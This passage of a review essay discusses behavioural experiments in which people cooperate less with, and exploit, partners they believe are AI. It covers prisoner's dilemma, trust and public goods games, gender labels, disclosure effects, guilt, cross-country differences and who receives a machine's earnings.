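Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration. This conclusion rests on written comments, because satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.11). In the comments, 36% of participants without the display expressed confusion about the fetcher, while 49% of those who always had the display described deliberately trying to influence what the fetcher did. ChatGPT identified the themes in these comments, and the first author checked them. The comments suggest that the display helped people form a strategy, but people can try to steer a partner without feeling that it is a good partner.

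The display may also have added little to what participants could work out themselves. The fetcher's movements already revealed much of what it believed, and it followed the same rules in every group. Scores could improve only if participants chose clearer routes, which many were already trying to do.

#### When communication can help

In the drone task, participants who expected a partner to choose as they would were more willing to delegate. When this sense of shared intent is weak, explaining the partner's thinking will help only if the person has misunderstood it. A partner with different priorities can describe them perfectly and still choose the wrong location. In the town-search experiment by Bhat and colleagues, the robot gained trust by adopting the person's priorities, not just by learning them.

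The fetcher game is a weak test of the remaining case, in which the goals match but the person doubts it. Participants knew from the start that both players had the goal of meeting at the station in as few steps as possible. The display showed whether the fetcher had understood where they were going, not whether it was trying to help. It didn't improve scores, but a statement of goals might still help someone who suspects a partner of having other aims.

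Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a machine communicated its intentions. In both, people trusted it more but the team did not perform significantly better. Such messages may change ratings without changing how well the partner's goals fit the person's, so a designer who looked only at the ratings could think a real mismatch had gone away.

Losing contact with a partner can reduce trust. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024), 22 people searched a mock fire scene for gas leaks with two wheeled robots. For half of them, the robots stopped responding for three minutes but carried on searching. These participants ended with lower trust, and their ratings of whether the robots had integrity and acted as part of the team changed for the worse compared with the other group's. However, the outage also deprived them of the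 robots' help, which they needed to inspect damaged pipes worth five points each.

### Male and female labels

People may also guess a partner's goals from a label unrelated to its design. In *AI’s assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the UK play ten single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner described as a human or an AI bot. In eight of the rounds, the partner was also described as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants also predicted what each partner would do. All the partners were fictitious and their moves were random.

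The table shows how often participants cooperated with each kind of partner.

| Gender label | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 7.2 points |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 0.5 points |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | −1.2 points |

The partner's gender affected cooperation much more than whether the partner was human or AI. Participants cooperated with supposed women 23 points more often than with supposed men, and with "female" AI 15 points more often than with "male" AI. Overall, they cooperated with humans only about three points more often than with AI, which was not statistically significant. Among female partners, they cooperated with humans seven points more often than with AI (*p* = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons and would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

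Participants' predictions help explain the gender gap. Of those who defected against a male partner, human or AI, 82% expected the partner to defect too. Of those who defected against a female partner, 51% expected defection, while 49% expected cooperation and took advantage of it. Bazazi and colleagues write in their summary that participants distrusted male AI more than male humans, but in their detailed results, distrust was the most common motive for defecting against male humans.

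The overall difference between human and AI partners was small because two larger differences mostly cancelled out. People were more willing to take advantage of a machine but less afraid of being cheated by one. Combining the published percentages shows that participants exploited a partner they expected to cooperate in about 15% of choices with humans and 21% with AI. They defected against a partner they expected to defect in about 35% of choices with humans and 31% with AI.

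Men accounted for most of the difference. They cooperated with humans 47.9% of the time and with AI 42.7% of the time, while women cooperated with humans 52.9% of the time and with AI 51.9%.

Bazazi and colleagues suggest that cooperation with AI was higher than in earlier studies because giving the bots a gender made them seem more human. Their results give this idea little support. If it were right, the gap in cooperation between human and AI partners should be widest for partners without a gender, but it was close to zero for them and widest for partners labelled female. Even so, a bot that "does not identify with a gender" may sound more like a person than one described without any mention of gender. A fair test would need to include some bots with no gender information.

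## Fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with mislabelled partners

Bazazi and colleagues' participants met a new partner in every round, so they could not learn from experience whether a particular machine would cooperate. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study, each of the 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, which was either another participant or a learning program. The researchers told about half of the participants that a human partner was a machine or that a machine partner was human.

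The researchers collected their data in December 2017 and January 2018. By the time they published the results in 2019, Google had introduced Duplex, a voice assistant that made bookings by phone and sounded human enough to fool the person who answered. Critics wanted Google to disclose at the start of each call that the caller was a machine. The experiment gives an estimate of how much such disclosure might reduce cooperation.

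### The four groups and the program

| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 170 | 180 |
| The program | 160 | 188 |

The participants all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. After the game, the researchers asked them to recall what they had read about their partner, and excluded the ten who got it wrong, along with their partners. This check shows that the rest remembered the label, though some may not have believed it. The false label was at least plausible. In earlier experiments, reported in *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) found that many people could not tell a closely related program from a human player.

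The program, S++, starts by working out a set of possible strategies from the rules of the game. Some are cooperative, some try to bully the partner into accepting less, and one simply learns from the partner's moves. To choose among them, S++ uses an *aspiration level*, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. This begins at 3 points, the payoff when both players cooperate. S++ discards any strategy that could not earn that much, follows one of the others for *m* rounds, and then updates the level:

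new level = λ^*m* × old level + (1 − λ^*m*) × average payoff in those rounds

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level changes. Suppose λ^*m* is 0.9 and both players have been defecting, for 1 point each. The level falls from 3 to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Because 1 point is below its aspiration, S++ also starts trying other strategies.

S++ keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner because its payoff meets its aspiration level. It tentatively forgives an occasional defection but punishes a long run of them. If the defections continue, its aspiration level keeps falling, and it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation again.

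### The results by round

The researchers estimated the effect of the label separately for each of the first three rounds. The last column below converts their estimates into probabilities, assuming a standard logistic model and a person who would cooperate with a supposed bot half the time.

| Round | Effect of the "human" label (log-odds) | Standard error | Cooperation with a supposed human |
|---|---|---|---|
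| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 60% |

The label had no significant effect in round 1 but did in rounds 2 and 3, even after the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. The partner's behaviour mattered more than the label. In round 2, the partner's cooperation in round 1 added 0.98 to the log-odds that the participant would cooperate, about twice the effect of the label.

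Participants continued to cooperate less with supposed bots through round 50. In a model of all 50 rounds, the label had a clear effect, with no sign that it grew or shrank. Cooperation between real humans declined over the game, while people paired with S++ cooperated at a steady rate, whichever label it had. Overall, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with humans. A likely reason, according to Crandall and colleagues, is that many of their human players broke off mutual cooperation after establishing it, which S++ rarely did.

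### The cost of disclosure

Disclosing that S++ was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. Given the overall rate of 46%, this implies that people cooperated in about 51% of rounds when they thought S++ was human and 41% when they knew it was a bot. For most of the game, the disclosed bot also did worse than a human whose partner knew they were human. It caught up near the end, but only because cooperation between humans had declined.

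As a possible remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who knew they were playing a bot but got no advice.

The advice was reasonable, since people who cooperated more with the program also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), although this is partly because S++ treats cooperative people better. Participants may not have believed the advice, or may have thought they could do better than the average player. The advice also covered which behaviour earned more but not how the bot would act, so someone who expected the bot to defect might have seen no reason to change their mind.

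The researchers suggest that people might accept some concealment in return for better cooperation, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury judges only the playing. But a bot can't ask each person for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

The ten-point loss applies to one program in a game without conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat with their partner before every round and found that people cooperated with GPT-5.2, a language model, no less than with a human.

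### Why the gap did not close

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no significant gap in round 1 but a lasting one afterwards. If the label affected only priors, the gap should instead have shrunk over the game, as it did in the first section's updating example (from 20 points to about 3 after 50 choices).

The lack of a gap in round 1 is weak evidence against the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for that round runs from about −0.16 to 0.42, so a moderate effect is possible, and the increase from round 1 to round 2 is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. People also have good reason to cooperate at the start of a long game, whatever they expect, because they risk little by finding out how the partner will respond, so a difference in expectations might show up only in later rounds.

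The lasting gap is harder to explain by priors alone, unless participants saw different evidence under the two labels.

#### A partner that adapts

People who knew S++ was a bot defected against it more, so its aspiration level fell further. This made the program less likely to seek mutual cooperation with them, even though its code was the same. Participants therefore saw different evidence depending on whether they knew it was a bot.

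Suppose a participant expects a partner she believes is human to cooperate with probability 0.6 and one she believes is a bot to cooperate with probability 0.4, and holds these expectations as firmly as in the earlier example. She cooperates whenever her estimate of the partner's probability of cooperating is above 0.5. The partner cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move.

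| Rounds played | Expected cooperation, "human" | Expected cooperation, "bot" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

She cooperates with the supposed human, who cooperates in return, but defects against the supposed bot in the first two rounds. That partner then begins to copy her, and she takes its defections as proof that she was right. The gap almost triples even though the partner follows the same rule under both labels. S++ is more forgiving than this partner, so the effect in the experiment was probably smaller. Real human partners retaliate too, so the same thing could happen in the groups without a program.

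However, adaptation cannot explain how the gap began. By round 2, participants had seen only their partner's opening move, which the partner chose before seeing any of theirs. Among participants who had seen the same opening move, those who thought it came from a bot still cooperated less in round 2.

#### A different reading of the same moves

Participants may have interpreted the same move differently, taking a human's cooperation as an offer to work together but a bot's as a fixed rule they could exploit. This explanation fits the results by round most naturally, because there are no moves to interpret in round 1.

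In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves for all three partners. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and about 48% with each of the supposed machines. The difference came mainly from the men.

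In interviews afterwards, participants said they had wanted a lasting, mutually profitable relationship with the partner labelled human. With the supposed rule-based program, they had defected early to find out how it would punish them. They described its defections without emotion, and one participant called them "just the fixed choices of code", whereas defections by the supposed language model made some participants angry. Participants may have been wrong about why they made their choices, and GPT-4 Turbo adapted to each player, so its moves were not identical across labels. But the interviews suggest that people test machines in ways they would not test a person.

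#### A weaker obligation

People may also feel they owe a machine less. One of the 30 participants pointed out that the rule-based program could not receive any money. Someone who thinks this way can defect without harming anyone and may feel little guilt. Experience would not close a gap with this cause, because a bot that cooperated in all 50 rounds would still have no use for the points.

This explanation accounts for the gap's persistence better than for its absence in round 1, because a person who owes a bot nothing could defect from the start. But a player who cares only about points would still have reason to cooperate early, to get the bot to cooperate later.

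#### A gap that did close

In another experiment, people overcame an initial bias against bots that were labelled as such. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave a "selector" 10 points in each of ten rounds. The selector could keep the points or invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple the amount and returned as much as they liked. The candidates were people or bots running on GPT-4o, and each could send the selector a message before the selector decided.

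When labels showed which candidates were bots, selectors who invested chose a human 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. They had learned that bots were more generous, returning 19 of the 30 points on average, while humans returned 12. Without labels, selectors showed no preference and kept underestimating what bots would return. The evidence for the reversal is modest because it comes from 15 groups and both percentages only just differ significantly from 50%. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer report covering three experiments and 975 people, reaches the same conclusion.

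This game is a fairer test of how people update their expectations, for two reasons. The bots had no memory of earlier rounds, so a wary selector could not make them less generous. Selectors also could not exploit a generous bot; they earned most by choosing whichever candidate would return more. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that a bot is cooperative can take advantage of it by defecting. Better expectations might therefore close the gap in this game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

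### Rewards and punishments in a group

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (2025), Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues looked for a way to remove the machine penalty without letting machines pass as human. Nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, worth ten US cents in total, and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players.

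Each token a player contributes therefore returns only 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.4 to each of the other three. The table shows what a player has at the end of the round.

| | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The other three each contribute 20** | 32 | 44 |
| **The other three contribute nothing** | 8 | 20 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more in a single round by holding back, but all players earn more if everyone contributes (32 each) than if nobody does (20 each).

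Every player was human. The researchers told some groups this, but in others they told each player that the other three were computer programs. The groups played 20 rounds of one of five versions of the game. In the versions with rewards or punishments, a player could pay 4 tokens after each round to give another player 12 or take 12 away. The machine penalty here is how many fewer tokens people contributed per round when they thought the others were machines.

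| Version | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Players see only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Players see each person's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Contributions visible, rewards allowed | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Contributions visible, punishments allowed | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Contributions visible, both allowed | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each increased contributions in both kinds of group, so the gap between the groups remained. It disappeared only when players could use both rewards and punishments.

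#### Why it took both

Makovi and colleagues found that when the game allowed only rewards, players who thought their partners were human kept contributing about the same amount after being rewarded. Those who thought their partners were machines contributed less after two or three rewards, as if to find out whether they could get the same rewards for less. People in the interviews similarly described defecting early to test a rule-based program.

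When punishment was also possible, players stopped these tests, and their contributions to supposed machines and supposed humans settled at the same level. Punishment alone did not have this effect, because it raised contributions by about the same amount under both labels, as people tried to avoid a fine.

The gap apparently closed mainly because of the threat of punishment rather than its use, since players took only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. When only rewards were available, players rewarded supposed humans in 73% of possible cases and supposed machines in 47%. Both rates fell when punishment was added, so more frequent rewards do not explain why the gap closed.

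The researchers stress that they came up with this explanation after seeing the data. They had not expected the combination to be special and did not design the experiment to test why it might be.

Having both tools rather than only one raised contributions in the supposed-machine groups by 1.8 tokens and was associated with a drop of 1.0 token in the human groups. The drop was not statistically significant, but it accounts for about a third of the estimated narrowing of the gap between the groups. Someone who wants people to cooperate as much as possible, whatever they think their partners are, would gain little from adding a second tool.

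The combination also may not work better than punishment alone. Judging from the confidence intervals, the penalty with both tools was about 2.7 standard errors smaller than with rewards alone, but only about 1.7 smaller than with punishments alone, which could be due to chance.

#### What players learned from each other

Makovi and colleagues argue that because humans made every decision, any drop in contributions must come from what people assumed about their partners. The label did cause the drop, but as with S++, it also changed the behaviour people saw. In a supposed-machine group, all four players thought the others were machines. If each contributed a little less at first, each then saw the other three contribute less, which was a further reason to hold back. A small initial bias could grow this way even if nobody judged a machine's contributions more harshly than a person's.

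Another result suggests that obligation matters too. In the version where players saw only the total, the researchers told some groups that just one or two of the other players were machines. These players contributed as much as those who thought everyone was human. If people held back because they expected machines to contribute little, groups with two machines should have contributed somewhat less. The result fits better with people holding back because nobody else would benefit, since one other human could then be enough to make them contribute.

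## One-shot games that measure expectation apart from cooperation

Karpus and colleagues had 1,975 people in the United States each play one game once, against an anonymous person or an AI agent, to avoid the complications of repeated play. In eight of the nine experiments, participants also predicted whether the other player would cooperate. With these predictions, the researchers could distinguish between two explanations for the machine penalty, distrust of machines and algorithm exploitation, although both could be partly right.

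Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned 50 cents plus up to $2, depending on their points. They first had to show that they understood the payoffs, and 48% of those who logged in failed this test, so the people who remained were unlikely to defect because they had misread the rules. In each game, the AI cooperated as often as people had with each other.

### What each game rules out

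In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second player chooses between giving each player 70 points and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing.

The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so a second player who defects cannot be doing it for self-protection. The first player has nobody to exploit. If the first player thinks the second will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 70*p* points on average, which is more than a safe 30 whenever *p* is above 43%. Low expectations of machines should therefore change what first players do, and a readiness to exploit machines should change what second players do.

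In the other three games, both players choose at the same time. The table shows the points that a player earns.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the player cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Chicken | 70 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In Chicken, the worst result comes when both players defect. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 20 + 50*p* on average and defecting earns 100*p*, so cooperating earns more when *p* is below 40%. Someone who expects a machine to be selfish therefore has a reason to cooperate with it more. If people cooperate less with machines in Chicken, low expectations of the machines' cooperation are unlikely to be the reason.

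The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects gets 50 points whatever the partner does, while a player who cooperates gets 100 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defecting against a cooperative partner earns 50 points less than cooperating, and its only benefit is a lead over the partner. People who defect against machines for selfish gain should therefore stop in this game, while those who want to finish ahead should continue.

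### Equal expectations, unequal cooperation

The table shows what participants predicted and what they did in the first four experiments.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 51% | 49% | 36% |
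| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants' expectations of humans and of the AI did not differ significantly in any game, but their cooperation did, most of all among second players in the Trust game. When the AI cooperated, only about a third of these players cooperated in return, 42 percentage points fewer than when a human did. With 73 people facing a human and 77 facing the AI, the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from roughly 27 to 56 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

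First players treated the AI much as they treated humans. This fits the idea that people exploit AI, because cooperating was in the first players' own interest. But their reasons may have differed. Participants who had cooperated with an AI more often gave selfish reasons for their choice, while those who had cooperated with a human more often mentioned the benefit to both players.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less secure. Each game had about 100 people per group and a gap of 13 points. Karpus and colleagues reported *p*-values of 0.028 and 0.025, but they used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would double these values to about 0.06 and 0.05. The Chicken result is still informative because low expectations of a partner should have raised cooperation in that game.

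In the Stag Hunt, the gap was six percentage points and not significant. Its confidence interval runs from about −5 to 16 points, which includes 13, so the result does not show that the gap was smaller than in the other games. The participants who expected the AI to cooperate provide better evidence against competitiveness. Only 7 of these 79 people defected, which would have put them ahead of the AI but earned them 50 fewer points than cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earned more points, 24 of 52 such people defected. Karpus and colleagues add that the 7 defectors in the Stag Hunt were less confident in their predictions, so some may have wanted the safe 50 points.

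The predictions also count against the idea that people treat machines as they treat strangers from another group. Earlier research with the same games found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them. Karpus and colleagues found no such pessimism about AI. They also used reaction times to test whether people decide more deliberately and less intuitively when facing a machine than when facing a person, and rejected that explanation too.

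### Splitting the gap in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma had the largest difference in expectations, 59% against 51%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it could still account for some of the 13-point gap in cooperation. The published counts allow an estimate of how much.

| | Human partner (100 people) | AI partner (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation | 59 | 52 |
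| Of these, cooperated | 42 (71%) | 28 (54%) |
| Expected defection | 41 | 49 |
| Of these, cooperated | 7 (17%) | 8 (16%) |

Suppose that the AI group had held the human group's expectations but had otherwise behaved as it did. Then 59% of the group would have expected cooperation, and 54% of those people would have cooperated. The other 41% would have expected defection, and 16% of them would have cooperated. The overall rate would have been

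0.59 × 0.538 + 0.41 × 0.163 = 0.385.

The actual rate was 35.6%, so equal expectations would close about 3 points of the 13-point gap. The other 10 or so come from participants who acted differently on the same expectation. Nearly all of that difference is among those who expected cooperation, because the two groups responded to expected defection in almost the same way. If the human group is given the AI group's expectations instead, expectations account for 4 points rather than 3.

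Distrust explains less of the extra defection against the AI than exploitation does, even though both kinds of defection were about 7 points more common in the AI group. There, 24% of participants defected while expecting cooperation, compared with 17% in the human group, and 41% defected while expecting defection, compared with 34%. But many of the people who expected the AI to defect would have defected anyway. Changing someone's prediction from defection to cooperation raises the chance of cooperation in the AI group only from 16% to 54%, so a difference of 7 or 8 points in expectations changes cooperation by about 3 points.

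These estimates come from small groups. The difference between 71% and 54% compares 59 people with 52, and its confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 35 points. The interval for the difference in expectations reaches 21 points. A difference that large would account for about 8 of the 13 points, so expectations could explain most of the gap in this game. By the same calculation, expectations account for none of the gap in Chicken.

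#### How good are the predictions?

Some participants acted as if they did not believe their own predictions. Among first players in the Trust game who predicted that the second player would defect, 23 of the 43 paired with a human cooperated, as did 31 of the 46 paired with an AI. If their predictions were right, they gave up a safe 30 points and would get nothing.

Part of the reason may be that the question allowed only two answers. Someone who puts the chance of cooperation at 45% should predict defection and still cooperate, because the break-even point is 43%. That can apply only to people whose estimates fall in the narrow range between 43% and 50%, though. Others may have answered carelessly, since the researchers did not pay for accurate predictions. They chose not to because a participant who could earn money from a prediction might cooperate but predict defection, as insurance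 against being left with nothing.

Careless answers put some people in the group that expected the opposite of what they did. This tends to make expectations look less important than they are, so the figure of 3 points may be too low. The large gap among second players in the Trust game is not affected, because they knew what their partner had done and the conclusion does not depend on their predictions.

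### Did the description make the AI seem human?

Before playing, participants in the first four experiments read that the AI was being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions "similarly to what is found in human population". This description of its behaviour was accurate, but it may also explain why participants expected the same of the AI as of a person. In the drone task, where the partner was called only "a robot", participants thought it was less likely than another player to make the same choice as they would.

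This objection matters more for the study's conclusion about expectations than for its conclusion about exploitation. If the description raised expectations of the AI, the experiments cannot show what people normally expect of machines. But equal expectations, whatever their cause, make it easier to see whether people exploit a machine when they have no more reason to fear it than a human. The description could even have reduced exploitation by making the AI seem more like a person.

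Karpus and colleagues partly tested the objection in four more experiments, in which 422 people played the Trust game and 214 played Chicken, all against an AI. For half of them, the researchers left out the sentence about resembling humans. The other half learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected the AI to be less cooperative than a human, and both still exploited it in the Trust game.

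In Chicken, people cooperated with the AI more than before. The researchers attribute this to a mix of less exploitation, more caution about risk and a greater general willingness to cooperate, possibly because they ran these experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic. These explanations are hard to separate because everyone in the new experiments faced an AI, and the only human group available for comparison had played in 2019.

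The evidence on the wording is therefore good for the Trust game and unclear for Chicken. The researchers did not repeat the prisoner's dilemma, which had the largest difference in expectations, without the sentence about humans. However, Bazazi and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with partners described only as AI bots of various genders. Participants who had predicted cooperation made 41% of the defections against these bots, compared with 30% of the defections against humans.

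### Taking advantage of kindness

The second player in the Trust game might not see the first player's cooperation as kind, because it may be purely selfish: a first player who expects the second to cooperate can expect to earn 70 points by cooperating instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues designed a new game, Reciprocity, for their ninth experiment, with 326 people. In this game, one player has to be kind.

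The first player can end the game or let it continue. If it continues, the second player has the same choice. If the second player also continues, the first player finally chooses between two stars each and four stars for the first player with none for the second. Each star was worth 50 cents.

The second player could secure as many stars by ending the game as by continuing, so continuing risked everything for no gain. It made sense only if the second player wanted to help the first and trusted them not to take advantage. The first player's opening move made sense only if they expected the second player to be kind. The researchers could therefore infer expectations from choices alone, without unpaid predictions.

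First players continued in 86% of games with a human and 91% of games with an AI. When the partner also continued, 43% of those playing with a human shared equally, compared with 22% of those playing with an AI. Only 49 people playing with a human and 51 playing with an AI reached this last stage. The interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 39 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

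#### Guilt

After each game, participants rated how happy, relieved, victorious, angry, guilty and disappointed they felt. The largest difference between AI and human partners was in guilt, among people who had taken all four stars. Those who had exploited a kind AI felt significantly less guilty than those who had exploited a kind human (*p* = 0.0003).

Guilt could plausibly explain algorithm exploitation. If people cooperate with each other partly to avoid feeling bad, and they expect to feel less bad about exploiting a machine, the selfish option becomes more attractive. The ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed how guilty people expected to feel, because participants gave them after choosing, and those who had taken a partner's money may have wanted to believe that it did no harm.

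People who exploit a human are probably those who mind least, since the others choose to share, while people who exploit an AI include many who would have shared with a human. Because of this selection, comparing guilt between the two groups could understate how much less guilt the same person would feel about exploiting a machine.

Karpus and colleagues consider why people might feel this way. One possibility is that people dislike earning more than another person but don't mind earning more than a machine. Another is that people see less reason to return a machine's cooperation. A human who cooperates has weighed their own interests against someone else's and given something up, which creates a reason to do the same in return. People may think a machine has only done what its programmers designed it to do, and so has sacrificed nothing. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*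 (2026) similarly describes people as giving machines "weaker claims to reciprocal treatment" even when the machines follow a cooperative strategy.

### The same games in Japan

If people exploit machines because they feel little guilt about it, they should exploit them less where they feel more guilt. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested this indirectly by repeating the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions into Japanese and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in 2019.

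They had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit AI, though perhaps less. The survey evidence was mixed. In some surveys, people in Japan were more inclined than Americans to think that robots can have emotions, but in others they viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did.

| | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
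| Cooperated as second player, Trust | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |
| Expected cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | 48% | 45% | 59% | 51% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants treated human and AI partners almost identically. In the Trust game, they cooperated ten percentage points less with the AI, but not significantly so. Their expectations of the two partners also did not differ significantly across both games combined, although in the Trust game 82% of second players expected cooperation from a human and 70% from the AI.

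The experiment suggests that algorithm exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, but it does not show that exploitation is absent in Japan. The odds ratio for cooperation with AI versus human partners was 2.8 times as high in Japan, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.8. Most of this evidence comes from the Trust game. For the prisoner's dilemma alone, the interval runs from 0.5 to 5.9, which is consistent with no difference between the countries. Within Japan, among second players in the Trust game and prisoner's dilemma participants who expected cooperation, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

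The two datasets are also two years apart. Americans cooperated more with the AI in Chicken in 2020 than in 2019, so some of the contrast could reflect the date as well as the country. The date is a less convincing explanation for the Trust game, because Americans still exploited the AI there in 2020.

#### Guilt in the two countries

The researchers compared the feelings of people who had defected against a cooperative partner in either game. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans' average guilt rating was 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants felt similarly after exploiting either partner. Their average guilt rating for the AI was 2.5, higher than the Americans' rating for a human.

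The researchers checked whether Japanese participants used the rating scales differently by looking at games in which both players had cooperated. In those games, Japanese participants were just as ready as Americans to report extreme feelings. A difference in scale use would also not explain why only the Americans distinguished between the partners. However, when the researchers accounted for age, gender and other characteristics, the evidence that this guilt gap differed between the countries weakened, with *p* rising from 0.03 to 0.07.

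People in Japan felt more guilt about AI and exploited it less, as the guilt explanation predicts. But the comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to think that humans can wrong a robot. They may also care more about their reputation even when a machine is watching, or, without feeling any guilt towards the machine, be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from what it earns.

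### Who receives the machine's money?

In most of the American experiments, participants learned only that their own points would become money. Exploiting a human took up to $1.40 from someone, but participants could reasonably think that exploiting the AI took nothing from anyone. They could therefore have felt less guilt about exploiting the AI because they correctly judged who would get hurt, without having any special attitude towards machines.

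This ambiguity is common. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions from 160 studies with machine players and found that 132 gave no information about what happened to the machine's earnings. In 14, the machine supposedly earned the money itself, and in 5 nobody received it. In only 9 did the money go to a person, either the programmer or someone outside the game.

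The researchers then compared all of these arrangements in one experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Some played a dictator game, in which one person chooses how to divide money and the other has no say. Because the partner does nothing in this game, the participant's expectations are irrelevant. Each participant made 30 choices between two divisions, one of which was better for them, and the researchers paid out one choice at random. Others made the same kind of choice after a partner had either handed them the decision or declined to.

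The table shows how often participants chose the less selfish division across both games.

| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants get no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

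Participants shared about half as often with a machine as with a human when the instructions did not mention the machine's earnings. Telling them that a person would receive those earnings closed about three-fifths of the gap. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the rest remained because a recipient seems more distant when the money goes through a machine.

It made no significant difference whether the money went to the programmer or to an uninvolved person, so participants apparently cared little about whether the recipient had earned it. The programmer was one of the researchers, who put the money into the research budget.

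#### Being ahead of a machine

The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave to the partner's money. When a participant has more than the partner, the model describes their satisfaction as

(1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money.

A participant with β = 0 cares only about their own money. If β is above zero, they will give up as much as β/(1 − β) pounds to raise the partner's earnings by one pound. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so participants would pay about 53 pence. With a machine whose earnings went to a person, they would pay about 31 pence. With the other machines, β was close to zero.

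Participants who had *less* than the partner, by contrast, gave almost no weight to the partner's money, whether the partner was a human or a machine. People seem to dislike having less than a partner of either kind, but dislike having more only when the partner is human. This fits the lack of guilt about exploiting machines, and it shows that people do not entirely ignore a machine's earnings.

The same pattern held for returning favours. Participants gave more weight to a partner's money if that partner had acted kindly, whether the partner was a human or a machine that earned money for someone. Kindness made no difference when the machine earned money for nobody.

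#### Convenient beliefs

People who received no information behaved much like those who knew the machine kept the money. When the researchers asked them afterwards where the money went, 42% said nobody received it, and 4% said the experimenter kept it. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play. Only 18% of them thought nobody received the money, and 21% thought the experimenter kept it.

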